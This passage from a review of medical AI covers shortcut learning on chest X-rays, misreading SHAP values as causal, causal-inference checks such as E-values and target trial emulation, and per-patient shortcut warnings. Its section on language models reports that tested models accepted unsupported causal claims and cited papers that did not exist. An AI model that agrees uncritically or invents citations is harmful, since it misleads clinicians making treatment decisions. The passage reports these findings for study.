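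Achara and colleagues also tried to repair the models by weakening the signal from the squares that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for one network. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% for the same type of network and fell slightly for another. The researchers suggest that effusion does not appear in a fixed place, so a fixed map of squares is a poor guide to which parts of the image the network should use.

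### Asking a language model to screen internal features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, tried to find shortcuts without specifying the cue. They tested this with chest drains, using 1,152 training X-rays. Half showed a collapsed lung with a drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly.

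Fel and colleagues started with an existing X-ray network that represents each image as 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret because each one can respond to many things. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these numbers into 12,288 features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without one. They then used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe what each of these features highlighted and to score from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue.

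Thirty-eight features scored 8 or more, including chest drains, ECG leads, text printed along the top of the image and black padding at the bottom. Fel and colleagues used these features to estimate how the internal numbers changed when the cues were present, then penalized a new classifier for relying on that change. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result.

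The list of features is more impressive than the accuracy. The 56.0% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and because each group in the test had only 25 patients, it is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to show that the method beats balanced training.

The experiment also relied on drain labels, although the language model never saw them. Fel and colleagues used the labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they estimated the change, and to measure accuracy in the worst group, which they used to choose their settings. A developer who didn't already suspect a shortcut wouldn't have these labels. The improvement in accuracy also doesn't show how many of the 38 features were spurious. A language model could misclassify a subtle sign of disease as an artifact, or miss a cue that has no recognizable appearance. A developer should therefore treat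 the 38 features as possible shortcuts and test them by editing.

### Removing a known shortcut

Once a developer has found a shortcut and can label it, retraining on rebalanced data often works well. In their 2026 benchmark, Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion on X-rays where sex matched the disease 95% of the time, then tested them on X-rays where that pattern was reversed. The AUC was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.84 when they rebalanced the data by repeating the rarer combinations of sex and disease. The best methods, which forced the network to store sex and disease separately, with or without rebalancing, reached 0.85. One of these took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing alone. Separation helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where the AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98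 with rebalancing and separation together. Adding separation also left less trace of the cue. On the X-rays, a simple classifier could recover sex from the disease part of the network with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after both. All of these methods required labels for the cue, and each experiment involved only one cue. Müller and Berens warn that a network may learn another shortcut once the first is gone, so the developer has to test the retrained model again.

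## How can one test whether an association in patient records is causal?

Editing a patient's record is even easier than erasing a chest drain from an X-ray, but it also tests only the model. Changing "takes an acid-suppressing drug" from yes to no may lower the model's estimate of pneumonia risk even if stopping the drug would not change the patient's real risk.

Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk of pneumonia over the next year. Its list of most important inputs includes acid-suppressing drugs, which people take for heartburn, and patients who take them get pneumonia twice as often as those who don't. A doctor who sees the list may want to take patients off these drugs. That would prevent pneumonia only if the drugs cause it, and the list doesn't show whether they do.

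### What a SHAP value measures

Such lists often come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a patient's estimated risk among the inputs. It starts from the average risk, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and records how far the estimate moves at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. For input j out of n, the underlying formula is:

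φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( E[Y | S and j] − E[Y | S] )

S is a set of inputs already revealed, the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before j, and the last bracket is the change in estimated risk from adding j to S.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how an input with no effect can get a large value. In their simplified example, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises blood glucose by 40 points. The patients were supposed to fast before the test but ate breakfast, and each gram of carbohydrate raised their glucose by 0.4 points. The table applies their equation to two patients who both have a glucose of 125:

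| | Ate 40 g of carbohydrate | Ate 80 g of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of diabetes | 15% | 15% |
| Value for glucose | +12 points | −11 points |
| Value for breakfast | +20 points | −4 points |
| Estimated risk | 47% | Under 1% |

The values are correct because a large breakfast explains the second patient's glucose, which makes diabetes an unlikely explanation. But a reader who mistook the values for causal effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

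Model developers themselves sometimes misread SHAP values as causal effects. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning–Based Models to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, a study of dangerous heart rhythms, defines a SHAP value as a contribution to predicted risk but then says that a feature with a negative value "led to a lower risk of the event". By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value is not evidence that changing the variable would change the outcome.

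Associations between treatments and outcomes are especially easy to misread. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites an intensive care model in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors. Doctors often sedate patients who need a ventilator, so sedatives could predict a bad outcome even if they did no harm.

Martin and Haufe's modified version gives breakfast a value of zero, but the user has to supply the causal relations between the variables. *Causal SHAP* (2025) is designed to infer those relations from the data, which requires strong assumptions.

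### Why the records cannot settle the question alone

Suppose that frailty explains the whole association between the heartburn drug and pneumonia. Frail patients take the drug more often, and they also get pneumonia more often whether they take it or not:

| Pneumonia within a year | 1,000 patients who take the drug | 1,000 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 45 of 450 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Not frail | 11 of 550 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
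| All | 56 (5.6%) | 28 (2.8%) |

If the hospital does not record frailty, its researchers see only the last row. They would see the same row if the drug really doubled everyone's risk. With a million more records, they could estimate the ratio of 2 more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which explanation was right. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) makes the same point about software that infers causal relations from data, which can find stronger support for a false answer as it gets more data.

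The direction of causation can also be unclear. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can fit the data on two variables equally well. For example, a doctor might mistake the first cough of a lung infection for acid reflux and prescribe the drug, in which case the infection caused the prescription.

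Observational data cannot in general establish causation without added assumptions. The most important assumption is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same outcomes under the same care. Patients of every kind must also have had some chance of getting either option, and "the treatment" must mean roughly the same thing for everyone. A randomized trial makes the first assumption true on average by assigning treatment by chance. With hospital records, researchers have to argue for that assumption, and the checks below can only strengthen or weaken their argument.

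### Causal graphs and adjustment sets

A causal graph makes the assumptions explicit. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

- drug ← frailty → pneumonia
- drug → less stomach acid → pneumonia
- drug → hospital admission ← pneumonia

(The last line assumes that side effects of the drug sometimes put people in hospital.)

The graph determines the adjustment set, the variables that researchers should hold constant when they compare patients. Here the set contains only frailty. Comparing frail patients only with other frail patients, and non-frail patients only with each other, removes the false association in the table. Adjusting for stomach acid would hide part of any real effect, because the drug would act through it. Adjusting for admission would create a new false association, because both the drug and pneumonia lead to it. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed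 acyclic graphs*, warn that the traditional practice of adjusting for every "potential confounder" can add bias in this way.

Researchers can test parts of a causal graph. If the graph has no path between smoking and the prescription, smokers and non-smokers should be prescribed the drug equally often. If the rates differ, the graph is probably missing an arrow or a variable was measured badly. The graph may still be wrong even if the rates match, because graphs with different arrows can imply the same pattern, and the test cannot detect an unrecorded common cause.

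Clinicians may know of confounders that patient records omit. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing them pairs of similar patients, one treated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. If a doctor answers "she looked frail", the researchers have identified frailty as a confounder. The method has been tried mainly on partly simulated intensive care data, so it is unclear how many real confounders it would find.

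A graph could support a more useful warning than "correlation is not causation". In this example, the warning might read: "Frail patients take this drug more often, and this model has no information on frailty."

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. For a negative control outcome, researchers could check whether patients on the heartburn drug also get more pressure sores, which frailty makes more likely but the drug should not. For a negative control exposure, they could check whether eye drops for dryness, which older and frailer people also use more, are associated with pneumonia.

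Jackson and colleagues reported in 2006 that Americans aged 65 and over who were vaccinated against flu were 44% less likely to die during the flu season than those who weren't. But they were 61% less likely to die in the months before the season, when there was almost no flu to prevent. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

An association with a negative control is good evidence of bias, provided the true effect is zero. It doesn't show that the main association is entirely false, since the vaccine could still have prevented some deaths. Researchers who try 20 controls should expect about one to show an association by chance at the usual 5% level.

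Finding no association with the control outcome is evidence against only those biases that would also affect that outcome. Severe reflux can lead to a prescription and can also cause pneumonia by letting stomach contents into the lungs. It does not cause pressure sores, so the prescription could show no association with pressure sores even if reflux explained its association with pneumonia.

### The E-value

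The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start from two risk ratios. One is how much more common the confounder is among treated than untreated patients, and the other is how much it raises the risk of the outcome. If these are *a* and *b*, confounding can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most:

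B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting *a* and *b* equal, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the heartburn drug, RR is 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder associated with both the drug and pneumonia, by a ratio of 3.4 each, could explain the association away. If one ratio is smaller, the other must be larger. For example, a confounder that multiplies the risk of pneumonia by 2.5 would have to be six times as common among patients on the drug. Frailty, with ratios of 4.5 and 5 in the table, is strong enough to explain the association away.

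For a risk ratio below 1, researchers take the inverse first, so 0.5 also gives 3.4. VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, as in these studies of breastfeeding:

| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death from respiratory infection, formula only against breast milk only | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
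| Ovarian cancer in the mother, breastfeeding for 6–12 months against none | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Childhood leukemia, breastfeeding against none | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The leukemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But a much weaker confounder could explain it.

A small E-value means that modest confounding could explain the association, but it does not show that any confounding exists. If the E-value is large, weak confounders cannot fully explain the association, but strong ones still could, as could errors in measurement or in how patients were selected. Even a confounder as strong as the E-value is not always enough. Suppose a confounder is 3.4 times as common among patients on the drug as among the others, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by 3.4. It produces a risk ratio of 2 if everyone on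 the drug and 29% of the others have it, but a ratio of only about 1.5 if 34% and 10% do.

The E-value has drawn heavy criticism. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, and the E-values in those few were similar in size to the E-values in the rest. The same researchers had argued earlier, in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, that calculating E-values automatically may give people an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Kaufman (2020) called the E-value an imitation of the p-value, another single number that people use as an index of validity.

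In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accepted that Blum and colleagues had documented real misuse of E-values but thought the remedy was better reporting guidelines. They pointed out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, none of which reported E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

The critics are right on the point that matters most for an automatic warning, which is that the E-value formula uses only the risk ratio. A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4 whether the researchers adjusted for fifty variables or none. Printing E-values beside a model's top predictors would therefore add no information beyond the risk ratios. An E-value becomes useful when someone names a plausible confounder and has data on how strong it is.

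### Comparing hospitals

If the association between the drug and pneumonia is strong in one hospital and absent in another, it probably depends on something local, such as which patients are prescribed the drug. The drug's true effect could also differ between hospitals, for example because one gives higher doses. If the association is the same everywhere, the hospitals may share the same confounding, much as the two COVID-19 datasets shared a shortcut.

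A better test is therefore to compare hospitals that prescribe the drug for different reasons. Suppose one hospital gives it only to patients with symptoms, and another routinely gives it to all patients on certain wards. If frailty explains the association, the association should be much weaker in the second hospital. Researchers still have to assume that the hospitals' patients are otherwise similar.

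To find out whether an association holds in a new hospital, researchers have to examine the outcomes there. Running SHAP again is not enough. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* did this on outside patients to see whether the model's reasoning transferred. But the fitted model is the same in both places, so SHAP can assign an input a similar value even where that input no longer predicts the outcome.

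### Emulating a target trial

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as they can with existing records. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign patients to them, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome to measure, and how to analyze it. For the heartburn drug, they might compare patients who first get a prescription on a given day with similar patients who visit a doctor that day and don't get one.

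Starting everyone's follow-up at the moment of the treatment decision prevents some serious mistakes. If researchers instead counted as users everyone who filled a prescription at some point in the year, the drug would appear to prolong life even if it had no effect, because someone who died in February had less time to fill one than someone who lived until December. Without random assignment, researchers must also match or weight patients to make the groups comparable, and they can do so using only what the records contain.

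Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with the real trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that matched the trial's design closely. The difference was small enough to be due to chance in 79% of all pairs, 87% of the close ones and 68% of the rest. Emulated and real results were nearly equal on average, but the emulated ratios were about a quarter lower than the trials' for blood clots and a fifth higher for respiratory outcomes, though these estimates come from only nine and five pairs.

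This is the best evidence that one can sometimes get the right causal answer from records, but it probably overstates how reliable the method is. Only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered protocol, and researchers who know a trial's result can adjust their analysis until it agrees. The close emulations also excluded treatments that began in hospital and drugs with delayed effects. A hospital deciding whether to change inpatient care should therefore expect agreement nearer to the lower figures.

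If an emulation shows no effect where the simple comparison showed a large one, the predictor is a poor target for treatment, unless the emulation was too small or too inaccurate to detect the effect. If the effect remains, bad timing is a less likely explanation, but unrecorded frailty is as likely as before. TARGET, a checklist for reporting these studies, appeared in 2025. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) cautions that it is not a tool for judging a study's quality, so following it does not by itself make a causal claim more credible.

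### Language models as judges of causal claims

These checks take time and expertise, so people may want to ask a language model instead whether a predictor is a cause. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 claims of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and 6 unsupported.

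Seven of the models accepted all 11 supported claims, but no model rejected more than 3 of the 6 unsupported ones. Five models got 12 of the 17 right, only one more than a model that always answered "yes" would have. The best, Llama-4-Maverick, got 14. GPT-4o got 9 because it also rejected 5 of the supported claims.

The models also had to cite three papers for each claim they accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Of the 48 papers it cited, 28 existed, and 21 of those supported the claim. None of the 46 papers Mistral cited existed.

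The percentages are very uncertain because they are based on only six unsupported claims, and newer models may do better. The prompt asked each model to imagine it was trying to provide evidence for the claim, which may have encouraged it to agree. The models' training text may also have contributed. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used software to classify the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies, and 31% contained a causal claim. A model trained on this literature could easily learn to present correlations as causal.

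The models seem better at proposing confounders. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models the details of four published studies and asked them to calculate 11 E-values, judge whether confounding could explain each result and suggest three unmeasured confounders. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated every E-value correctly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. Xiang and colleagues found all four models' suggested confounders plausible.

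The models' verdicts are less useful. Three models' verdicts mostly followed the size of the E-value, the mechanical reading that critics had warned about, and DeepSeek's verdict was "possibly" every time. Nobody tested whether the suggested confounders affected the results. A stricter test would be to hide a confounder that a study had measured and check whether the model's suggestions included it.

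A further problem with testing whether models can draw causal graphs is that they may have memorized the answers. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name and variables of Asia, a standard test graph about lung disease, it reproduced every arrow, but it reproduced none in a newer graph about Alzheimer's disease. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that a later model, gpt-5-nano, could also reproduce Asia almost perfectly but little or nothing of the other graphs in the test.

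Performance was much worse on the newer graph. Srivastava and colleagues scored graphs by F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A method that questions a language model about one variable after another scored 0.93 on Asia and about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph, where it found roughly 9 of the 19 arrows and drew 4 false ones. Since GPT-4 could not recite the Alzheimer's graph, the correct arrows probably came from general medical knowledge. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, however, because an arrow counted as correct on the Alzheimer's graph if at least two of five experts had agreed on it, and the experts often disagreed.

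Combining the language model's graph with a statistical method raised the score to between 0.66 and 0.73. The score would probably be lower on hospital records, because Srivastava and colleagues simulated the patient data from the experts' graph, so there were no hidden confounders.

A language model can still draw on the literature when the exact graph is not in its training data. The claims that Ahmed and colleagues tested were not online as a set, but textbooks state that diabetes causes kidney disease. *DMCD* (2026) notes that variable names alone can give strong hints. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues built questions without real-world knowledge, and Srivastava and colleagues report that language models could not reliably infer causes from them.

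Medical facts that a model recalls from its training are often useful to a doctor, even if the model didn't reason its way to them. Recall is not enough when the question is about one hospital's data, because a model can recall what researchers have published about heartburn drugs and pneumonia, but not why the doctors on a particular ward prescribe those drugs. The model's list of possible confounders is worth giving to those doctors, who can add what they know to the causal graph. The model's answer that the drug causes pneumonia is not a good enough reason to remove a warning that the association may be spurious.

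## Can a model warn about a shortcut in a single patient's prediction?

The tests described so far evaluate a whole model or dataset, but a doctor looking at one X-ray would want to know whether the prediction for that image depends on a shortcut. A low uncertainty score doesn't rule this out, because a model can produce one even when it relies entirely on a shortcut.

### Why uncertainty scores miss the chest drain

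Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of which show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The model learns to predict pneumothorax only from the presence of a chest drain.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Risk the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 800 | 180 | 800/980 = 82% |
| No drain | 200 | 8,820 | 200/9,020 = 2.2% |

On new films from the same hospital, this model has an AUC of 0.89 and is perfectly calibrated. An emergency department then starts using it and sees 500 patients with a new pneumothorax. Nobody has treated them yet, so none has a drain, and the model gives all 500 a risk of 2.2%.

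No uncertainty score rises for these patients. The entropy of a 2.2% risk is 0.15 bits out of a possible 1. Five ensemble members that learned the same rule from the same films all predict 2.2%, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero. A distance score should not rise, because 90% of the training films also had no drain. With a 90% coverage target, the standard conformal set contains only "no pneumothorax".

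The scores even select the wrong patients for referral. The model's estimated chance of error is 18% for patients with a drain and 2.2% for those without. With a 10% cut-off for abstention, it would refer the patients with drains, whom doctors have usually diagnosed already, and classify the rest without referral.

Checking calibration in the emergency department might not reveal much. If the 500 cases were among 10,000 films, the true rate would be 5% and the model's estimate would be 2.2%, which looks like a mild shift. Recalibration would raise every patient's estimated risk to 5%. The model would then be calibrated again, but its AUC would be 0.5.

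Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain why good calibration and shortcuts occur together. Ordinary training pushes a model to match the disease rate in every group it can detect. If it can detect drains, and disease rates differ between films with and without them, it has to give the two groups different starting risks to be well calibrated.

Real networks also use features of the lungs, and ensemble members sometimes learn different cues. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, and coloured the training images by group to create a shortcut. When they tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training, the members made confident predictions that contradicted each other, and the epistemic score was close to its maximum.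 But when the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the members won't conflict if they all learn the same shortcut.

A film without a drain is also harder to warn about than an uncoloured zero, because films normally have no drain. Where the shortcut was strong, nearly every training digit had a colour, so an uncoloured zero was unlike almost all the training data.

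The best evidence from medical images concerns pleural effusion, which doctors also treat with chest tubes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used a dataset of 156,848 X-rays and let a model abstain when its confidence was low. Average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but in the group where it did worst, accuracy rose only slightly at some confidence cut-offs and fell at others, because many of its errors there were confident. That group would have done better if the model had given the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

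### The published chest-drain cases

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the drain problem by looking at mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a well-known type of network on the NIH's chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. Of the pneumothoraces, 80% had one. When the network predicted pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in films with a drain and 60% of the time in films without. Part of that gap would exist for any model, because pneumothorax is rarer in films without a drain, but the AUC differed too:

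| Training films | Test films | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The last two rows come from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the test with new networks and, for the Stanford films, new drain labels. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used drain labels generated by software and closely reproduced the NIH result.

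The overall AUC in the 2019 study was 0.87, which did not reveal the problem. A detector is meant for untreated patients, but they were a minority of the cases used to calculate that figure. (If both subgroups had the same comparison films, the overall AUC should be 0.91, so the three AUCs were probably calculated from slightly different films or labels.)

These gaps could partly arise because untreated patients have smaller pneumothoraces that are harder to detect, but this less easily explains Kina and Petersen's result. They trained a network on films in which drains were present in 75% of pneumothorax cases and 25% of the other films. Its AUC was 0.995 on test films with both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither, and 0.23 on films with only one of them. In that second group, the network usually gave patients with only a drain a higher risk than patients with only a pneumothorax. The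 exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 100 films. The drain labels also came mostly from another network, and Kina and Petersen kept only the films that network classified most decisively, which probably made the drains unusually easy to see.

The shortcut is not inevitable. Seah et al. (2021) tested a more comprehensively trained network, which had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax. Its performance did not drop by more than 0.05, their threshold for a meaningful decline, in any subgroup they examined.

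Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers distinct, unlabelled subgroups, and a model can fail on one of them even without using a shortcut. A hip-fracture model in the same study detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

Attempts to find such subgroups automatically have had mixed results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax films by the network's internal numbers. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of films had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of limb X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often do not follow the characteristics that hospitals record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via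 Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in how staff take an image can degrade performance without setting off a distance-based alarm. Clustering may also miss these differences, because training encourages networks to discard them from their internal numbers.

### A detector for a known cue

If developers know about the drain, they can train a second network to find it and attach a warning to the prediction. Detecting a drain is fairly easy. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on films held back for testing.

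Deciding whom to warn is difficult. In the invented example, a "drain visible" warning would appear on 980 training films and could prevent false alarms among the 180 healthy patients, but it would never appear for the 500 emergency patients. A "no drain visible" warning would appear for all 500, but also on 90% of the training films, so it would not indicate who is ill.

Kina and Petersen use drain status to correct the prediction instead. Their method adjusts the risks in both groups to a common disease rate. In terms of odds, the adjustment is:

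adjusted odds = model's odds × (odds at the common rate) / (odds in the patient's drain group)

Suppose the model also learned something about lungs, and the common rate is 10%. For an undrained patient, an estimated risk of 10% is well above the group's usual 2.2%, so the estimate rises to 35%. For a patient with a drain, an estimated risk of 90% is only slightly above the usual 82%, so the estimate falls to 18%. A large change could be a warning sign that the drain accounts for much of the original estimate. If the model uses only drains, every patient's estimate becomes 10%, which correctly shows that the model has no other information.

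In their experiment, this adjustment raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the films where drain and disease disagreed, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on the others. So the network had learned real signs of disease, but the shortcut had outweighed them. The adjusted number measures the evidence in the rest of the image, not the patient's actual risk, because patients with drains are more likely to have a pneumothorax. To apply the adjustment when using the model, the hospital also needs to know whether each patient has a drain.

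After a clinician raised the problem of drains, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) retrain the pneumothorax model using their detector. The share of false positives that occurred on films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. On drain-free films from a hospital in Nagoya, the model's AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

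After retraining, the model detected about 68% of undrained pneumothoraces at its default threshold but only 55% of those with a drain. According to its user guide, nobody has validated it for patients who already have a drain. A drain detector could automatically add that warning to the films it applies to. Few films have drains, so the warning would rarely appear. In an earlier IBM project, Graf, Sitek and colleagues paired a pneumothorax model with a chest-tube detector (*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, 2020). They report similar performance with and without tubes, and they found real missed cases in a large archive.

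### Editing one patient's image

A developer could also erase the cue from a patient's image and warn the doctor if the estimate changes sharply. Such changes can be large, as the COVID-19 study that swapped laterality markers showed. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite a similar result, in which adding a surgeon's pen marks to a photograph of a skin lesion could reverse a network's diagnosis.

In the invented example, erasing a drain would lower the predicted risk from 82% to 2.2%, a clear warning that the prediction depends on the drain. The emergency patients have no drain to erase. Adding one would raise their predicted risk from 2.2% to 82%, but it would do the same for a healthy patient. The edit therefore shows that the model relies on drains, but not which patients it has missed.

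Researchers can test for a shortcut by erasing the lungs from an X-ray, even if they don't know which cue the model might be using. If the model's estimate stays at 82%, the evidence for it must lie elsewhere in the image. *Mask of truth* (2024) describes earlier work in which COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy patients after researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. Low estimates are harder to interpret, because an estimate could stay at 2.2% either if the model doesn't use the lungs or if nothing in them raised the estimate.

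### Models trained to disagree

Ordinary ensembles fail to warn about a shortcut because their members learn the same cue, so some researchers train the members to differ. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) use an image generator to produce combinations of features that are rare or absent in the training data, such as a collapsed lung without a drain. They then train the ensemble's members to disagree about those images while still fitting the real ones.

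If one member relied on drains and predicted a 2.2% risk for an emergency patient, while another relied on the lungs and predicted 70%, the epistemic part of the uncertainty would be 0.43 bits instead of zero. Both members would predict a low risk for healthy people without drains, so this warning could separate those people from the emergency patients, which a drain detector could not do.

But rewarding disagreement does not guarantee that any member learns to recognise the disease. A member that stops using drains might use ECG leads instead. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), members of an ordinary ensemble used almost identical cues. When members were trained to disagree, using many extra images, about 10% to 15% stopped relying on colour in a task with simple shapes, and about 39% stopped relying on ethnicity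 in a task with photographs of faces. Neither task was medical, so the approach is promising, but these results don't show whether it works for clinical models.

### Comparing the highlighted region with the lesion

Another possible warning comes from comparing a heatmap with the location of the disease. If the model calls a breast tumour malignant but the heatmap highlights an area outside the tumour, something may be wrong. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a vision transformer, a common type of image network, could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while its highest-scoring patches lay outside the lesion. With an older type of network, the highest-scoring patches tended to lie on the lesion.

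Bai and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a sign of weak grounding in the lesion, but it would not reliably warn of shortcuts. Their score measures how similar each patch's internal numbers are to those of the whole image. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, vision transformers can store information about the whole image in background patches, so a high score there does not prove that the background determined the diagnosis. As with any heatmap, a good match would not rule out a shortcut.

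The comparison also needs an outline of the lesion. Bai and colleagues had outlines from experts, but a hospital would need a second model to draw them for new patients. When the diagnostic model misses a pneumothorax, it predicts no disease, so there is no positive finding to check. Zhao and colleagues found that their retrained model's heatmaps located pneumothoraces better than those of several large pretrained models in all five test collections. This result supports the retraining, but they did not test whether a poor match identified wrong predictions.

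None of these studies tested a shortcut warning prospectively, by attaching it to predictions for new patients and recording whether it caught errors. The medical experiments used existing images, and most were designed to improve or audit a model.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

The invented training set included 200 pneumothoraces without drains and 180 drains without a pneumothorax. Those 380 films make it possible to separate the drain from the disease. If instead every pneumothorax had a drain and no other film did, a model that detected drains and a model that detected collapsed lungs could give identical answers on every training film, with the same accuracy and calibration. No calculation on those films and their labels could show which model detected the disease. Generated images might make the two models disagree, but someone would still have to decide which one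 was right.

If nobody suspects the cue, the warning has to come from outside the model and its training data. It can come from someone who knows how the images were produced, or from patients in whom the cue appears without the disease or the reverse. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes such a cue in a dataset of retinal photographs. All the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, while those of the six other categories came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only the width of the file was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. The researchers found the problem by auditing where the images came from, and they rebuilt the dataset.

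For chest drains, the outside knowledge came from a radiologist who reviewed the errors and a clinician who knew that treatment follows diagnosis. Even experts can list only the subgroups they think of, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that new treatments can leave new marks on images and make an old list out of date. But once someone has noticed the drains, a useful warning needs no calculation for each patient. The same text could appear beside every low score in the emergency department: "Most of the pneumothoraces this model learned from had already been treated. Do not use a low score to rule out an untreated one."

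## Do clinicians decide better when they see these warnings?

An accurate warning helps only if the clinician notices it, understands it and changes the decision in the right direction. A doctor who sees that a model is 95% certain of pneumonia may trust the model more, finish sooner and agree with it more often, but all of these would be harmful if the model were wrong. Studies that measure only trust or speed therefore can't show whether a warning improves decisions. The COMPOSER study measured deaths but could not isolate the effect of the "indeterminate" label.

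### Trust and speed

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines infected areas of the spine on MRI scans. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the model's outline alone and half with an uncertainty map added.

| Average per scan | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
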